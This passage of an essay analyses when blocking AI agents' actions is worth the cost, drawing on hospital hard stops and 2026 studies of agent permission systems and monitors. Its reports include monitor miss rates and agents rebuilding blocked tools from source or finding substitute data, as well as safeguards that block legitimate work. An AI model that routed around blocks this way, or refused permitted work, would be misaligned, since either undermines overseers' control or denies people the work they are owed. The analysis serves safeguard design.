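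A hard stop can also cause delays without preventing anything. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital in California made every order for intravenous acetaminophen, an expensive form of a common painkiller, expire after 24 hours, so that doctors would consider switching the patient to a cheaper form. Use did not fall, apparently because doctors renewed the orders. Of 88 staff who answered a survey, 40 reported problems, most often delays for patients in pain. The hospital removed the limit after a year.

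Weaker safeguards can discourage correct actions too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which found better prescribing. But in one, surgical wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten preventive antibiotic treatment in heart surgery.

### When blocking is worth it

Let *q* be the share of blocked actions that are errors, *H* the average harm that such an error would do, and *D* the average cost of blocking a correct action. For each action it blocks, a hard stop prevents *qH* of harm on average and costs (1 − *q*)*D*. It is better than having no safeguard if

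*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*, or equivalently *q* > *D*/(*D* + *H*)

A warning stops only some of the errors, say a share *w*, but lets correct actions proceed. It therefore prevents *wqH* of harm. A hard stop is better than a warning only if the additional errors it stops outweigh the cost of the correct actions it blocks:

(1 − *w*)*qH* > (1 − *q*)*D*

This assumes that reading a warning takes no time. If warnings are frequent enough to take up significant time, that time counts in favor of the hard stop.

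Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's software flags 1,000 orders for warfarin and the antibiotic together, and 400 of them are errors. An error that goes through causes a serious bleed 2% of the time. Blocking a correct order leads to a serious infection or clot 1% of the time, which is as bad for the patient as a serious bleed.

| Safeguard | Serious bleeds prevented | Serious harms from delay | Net benefit |
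|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that stops half the errors | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Hard stop with slow exceptions | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Hard stop with fast exceptions | 8 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

The hard stop with slow exceptions is better than no safeguard but worse than the warning. If a pharmacist answers within minutes, as assumed in the last row, the risk from blocking a correct order falls to 0.2%. The best choice in this example therefore depends less on how firmly the software blocks an order than on how quickly a clinician with a good reason can get it approved.

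Suppose the theater's harness blocks its agent from deleting production databases, and staff make any legitimate deletions themselves. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that 2% of the blocked deletions would have been errors costing $50,000 each, and that each correct one takes $20 of staff time. On average, the hard stop prevents $1,000 of harm per blocked deletion and costs $19.60. It would still be worthwhile if only one deletion in 2,000 were an error.

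The theater could instead have staff approve each deletion, and for this option *w* has been measured. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine permission requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time. At that rate, approval would leave $864 of the $1,000 of expected harm. The testers were not working on their own projects, so the theater's staff would probably be more careful, but they would have to catch about 98% of the errors to match the hard stop.

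The same rule gives the opposite answer for files in staging. If restoring a wrongly deleted file costs $30 and a block costs $5, a hard stop is worthwhile only when more than 14% of the blocked deletions are errors. At an error rate of 2%, the theater should let the agent delete the files and restore any deleted by mistake.

### What the rule leaves out

Designers rarely know *q* well. In the Cincinnati neonatal unit, reviewers judged that nurses had probably intended 5 of 20 blocked doses, which puts *q* at 75%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. That range is enough to justify a hard stop that is worthwhile when *q* is above 20%, but it can't settle the matter if *q* must be above 70%. The value also changes over time. If an agent's model improves and the check stays the same, a larger share of the blocked actions will be correct.

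Rare catastrophes make *H* even harder to estimate. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 blocked actions and finds none that would have been catastrophic. The true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, catastrophes costing $10 million each would add $3,000 to the average harm per blocked action. A loss that would close the company also affects the average no more than many small losses with the same total. A company that could not survive losing its customer database should therefore block some deletions even when blocking has the higher expected cost.

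The rule also treats each block as separate, but frequent blocks give people a reason to avoid the safeguard altogether, as happened with the chemotherapy template. If needless blocks lead a third of users to switch a safeguard off, it will also miss errors in a third of later sessions. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code start in a mode that skips permission checks. A designer who counts only the minutes lost to each false block will therefore set *D* too low.

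### Emergency access

Hospitals can keep a strict rule and still reduce *D* by providing emergency access, often called "break the glass". Designated staff can bypass the block when waiting would be dangerous. The system records who did so, for which patient and why, and someone else reviews each case afterward. The review distinguishes emergency access from an ordinary override, which staff can come to use out of habit.

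Getting past a hard stop usually takes some effort. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes hard stops that let a user continue only after a step such as consulting a pharmacist. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines alerts that doctors at a Japanese hospital could override with a password. A personal password takes a few seconds to enter and ties the decision to one person.

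The counterpart for an agent is a temporary permission that a person grants outside the agent's session:

1. The harness refuses the action and sends a request to a person, naming the action, its target and the agent's reason.
2. The person opens the request in an application that the agent cannot reach, and looks at the target itself.
3. The person permits that action on that target, once, within the next 15 minutes.
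4. The harness runs the action, records it and cancels the permission.
5. A colleague later reviews the permissions granted that week.

In a hospital, the clinician at the bedside acts first and the review comes later, because the patient may not survive the wait. An agent should normally wait for review, since its reason for going ahead may rest on the same misunderstanding that led to the block. Waiting can do harm in an agent's task too, for example if the theater's website fails at night. The theater could put someone on call and let the agent take a reversible step in the meantime, such as showing customers a maintenance page.

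Claude Code's auto mode has parts of this arrangement. A second model decides whether the agent's actions may run, and Claude Code brings in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. The second model should never approve certain actions, such as sending private code to an outside service. A user who wants one of these has to run the command personally or leave auto mode. Running the command is closer to emergency access, because leaving auto mode also changes the checks on everything the agent does next.

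### How often agents' legitimate actions get blocked

Developers of permission systems for agents published several measurements of false blocks in 2026. *SafeClaw-R* (2026) tested an assistant for office work, *Parallax* (2026) used 50 ordinary development actions, and *FAVA* (2026) used 801 labeled cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test of the same system by outside researchers, who varied how specific the requests were and how much damage the actions could do.

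| System and setting | Legitimate actions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| *Parallax*, default | 0 of 50 |
| *Parallax*, maximum security | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| *SafeClaw-R*, office tasks | 7 of 205 (3.4%) |
| *FAVA* | 42.3% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, employees' calls | 0.4% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, first stage alone | 8.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode, stress test | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The systems can't be ranked by these rates because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Zero blocks out of 50 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

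The trade-off is clearest in Anthropic's figures for auto mode. A quick first filter errs toward blocking, and a second stage rechecks whatever it flags. The recheck cuts false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises the share of harmful actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The last two percentages are rough because they come from only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. If one call in 1,000 were harmful (an invented figure), the second stage would avoid about 8,100 false blocks in 100,000 calls and let through about ten more harmful actions. At that rate, the second stage is worth having unless the average harmful action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block.

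According to Anthropic, a false block usually leads to one retry. That retry may cost a few cents, and if so, the stricter filter would be the better choice when a harmful action would cost more than a few tens of dollars. The second stage therefore makes sense for routine commands, but it may be better to skip it for commands that can delete production data.

In the stress test, auto mode missed 81% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked a fifth of the harmless ones. Making it stricter or more lenient would reduce one error but increase the other, and reducing both requires better information. Many false blocks elsewhere also came from poorly defined rule conditions. *SafeClaw-R* held up users who were saving their contacts to their own desktop, because its rule did not distinguish a local folder from an outside service.

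In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much approval decisions improve with better information. Their system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, and a separate model reads a report of what changed and decides whether to keep the result. The test had 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool would damage a file, each paired with an otherwise identical task whose tool was harmless. A model that saw only the conversation and the command blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With the report, the same model blocked 1.0% of them, and it still blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks.

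The difference matters even more when dangerous tasks are rare. If one such task in 100 were dangerous, the share of blocked tasks that are real errors (*q*) would be at most 1.6% without the report and about 46% with it. But Caper can undo only what happens inside the copy, so it has to cut off the network while it tests a command.

Fixed restrictions also do measurable harm. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks with and without the kind of limits that companies impose. Under the strictest policy, agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could reach only approved websites. Seven tasks became impossible, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

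Agents rarely gave up when blocked. Most of the additional failures came from running out of time or submitting a wrong solution. When the researchers ran two tasks 100 times each with one agent, the median cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent was rebuilding blocked tools from source code or finding substitute data. Nobody had told the agents about the restrictions, and they saw only ordinary error messages, so clearer refusals might have saved some of this effort. The tests measured how the restrictions affected failures and cost, but they didn't measure how much harm the restrictions prevented.

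### The case for broad permissions

People mostly use agents for tasks whose steps they cannot list in advance. Writing narrow permissions therefore means guessing those steps, and the agent will fail where the guess is wrong, often on the unusual tasks where help is most valuable. Interruptions also slow the work. Among Anthropic's business customers who adopted auto mode, the people who used it submitted about 25% more code changes, though this may be because enthusiastic users switched first. If strict limits lead people to turn off every check, a broad permission with a few firm limits may also be safer.

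This argument is convincing when mistakes are easy to reverse, as in a sandbox or a staging copy with good backups. It also supports auto mode over constant requests for approval. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the human testers had approved. But the argument is weak when an agent could delete the only copy of something, because the time saved is small compared with the possible loss.

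Narrower permissions can also make an agent more reliable. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, the user asked for a database update, and the command for it would also have deleted three tables. Caper blocked the command and reported that the database had shrunk. The agent then made a backup, ran only the update script and finished the job. Agents safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and 17.6% with no approval step.

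On a second set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%, but agents also completed fewer tasks safely (48.6%, down from 57.4%) because they more often declined or stopped to ask.

*SafeCoEvo* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement from a harness that revises its own rules, instructions and memory after each task. Unsafe outcomes fell from 74.7% to 14.0%, while successful tasks rose from 22.7% to 76.1%. Restrictions alone cannot explain the rise in success, because when the researchers added only a fixed model to judge risks, unsafe outcomes fell to 28.1% but success rose only to 26.8%. Many of the tasks also involved attacks, which can divert an agent from its task in ways that ordinary work does not.

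The effect of narrow permissions depends mostly on whether they still cover the task. Davidovich and colleagues replayed a known solution to each task under the strictest policy. Where that solution still worked, agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. Where that solution failed but another was possible, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Before restricting an agent, a developer can run the same test by replaying tasks that people have already completed correctly, then widen any permissions that block them.
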